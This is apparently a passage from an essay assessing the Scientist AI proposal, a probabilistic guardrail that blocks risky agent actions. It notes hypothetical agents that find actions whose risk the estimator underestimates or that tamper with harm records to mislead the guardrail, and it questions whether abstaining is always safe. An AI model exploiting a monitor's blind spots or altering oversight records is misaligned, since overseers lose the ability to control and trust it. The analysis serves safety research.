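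The posterior is also hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate it directly, and the Scientist AI paper adds safety margins and abstention to allow for the network's errors. A margin works only if someone knows how large the errors are. The errors may be largest in unfamiliar situations, as they were for deep ensembles of digit classifiers. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory is even harder than estimating the average. An agent that proposes many actions may also find one whose risk the network underestimates.

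Restraining an agent this way also requires a definition of harm. A posterior can include several interpretations of a written rule, so an action that is harmful under even one plausible reading raises the estimated risk. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that their definition does not need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not what the predictor learns.

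The records of harm can also be wrong. If an agent interferes with them, the data will support the theory "harm is whatever gets recorded" over the correct one. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting interference itself as harm. The two theories make the same predictions until the first interference, so a cautious system could learn to avoid interfering before the records become misleading.

Even a well-defined guardrail needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. The Scientist AI analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. For a system that controls a power grid or monitors a patient, doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting, and developers would have to design and test a separate fallback.
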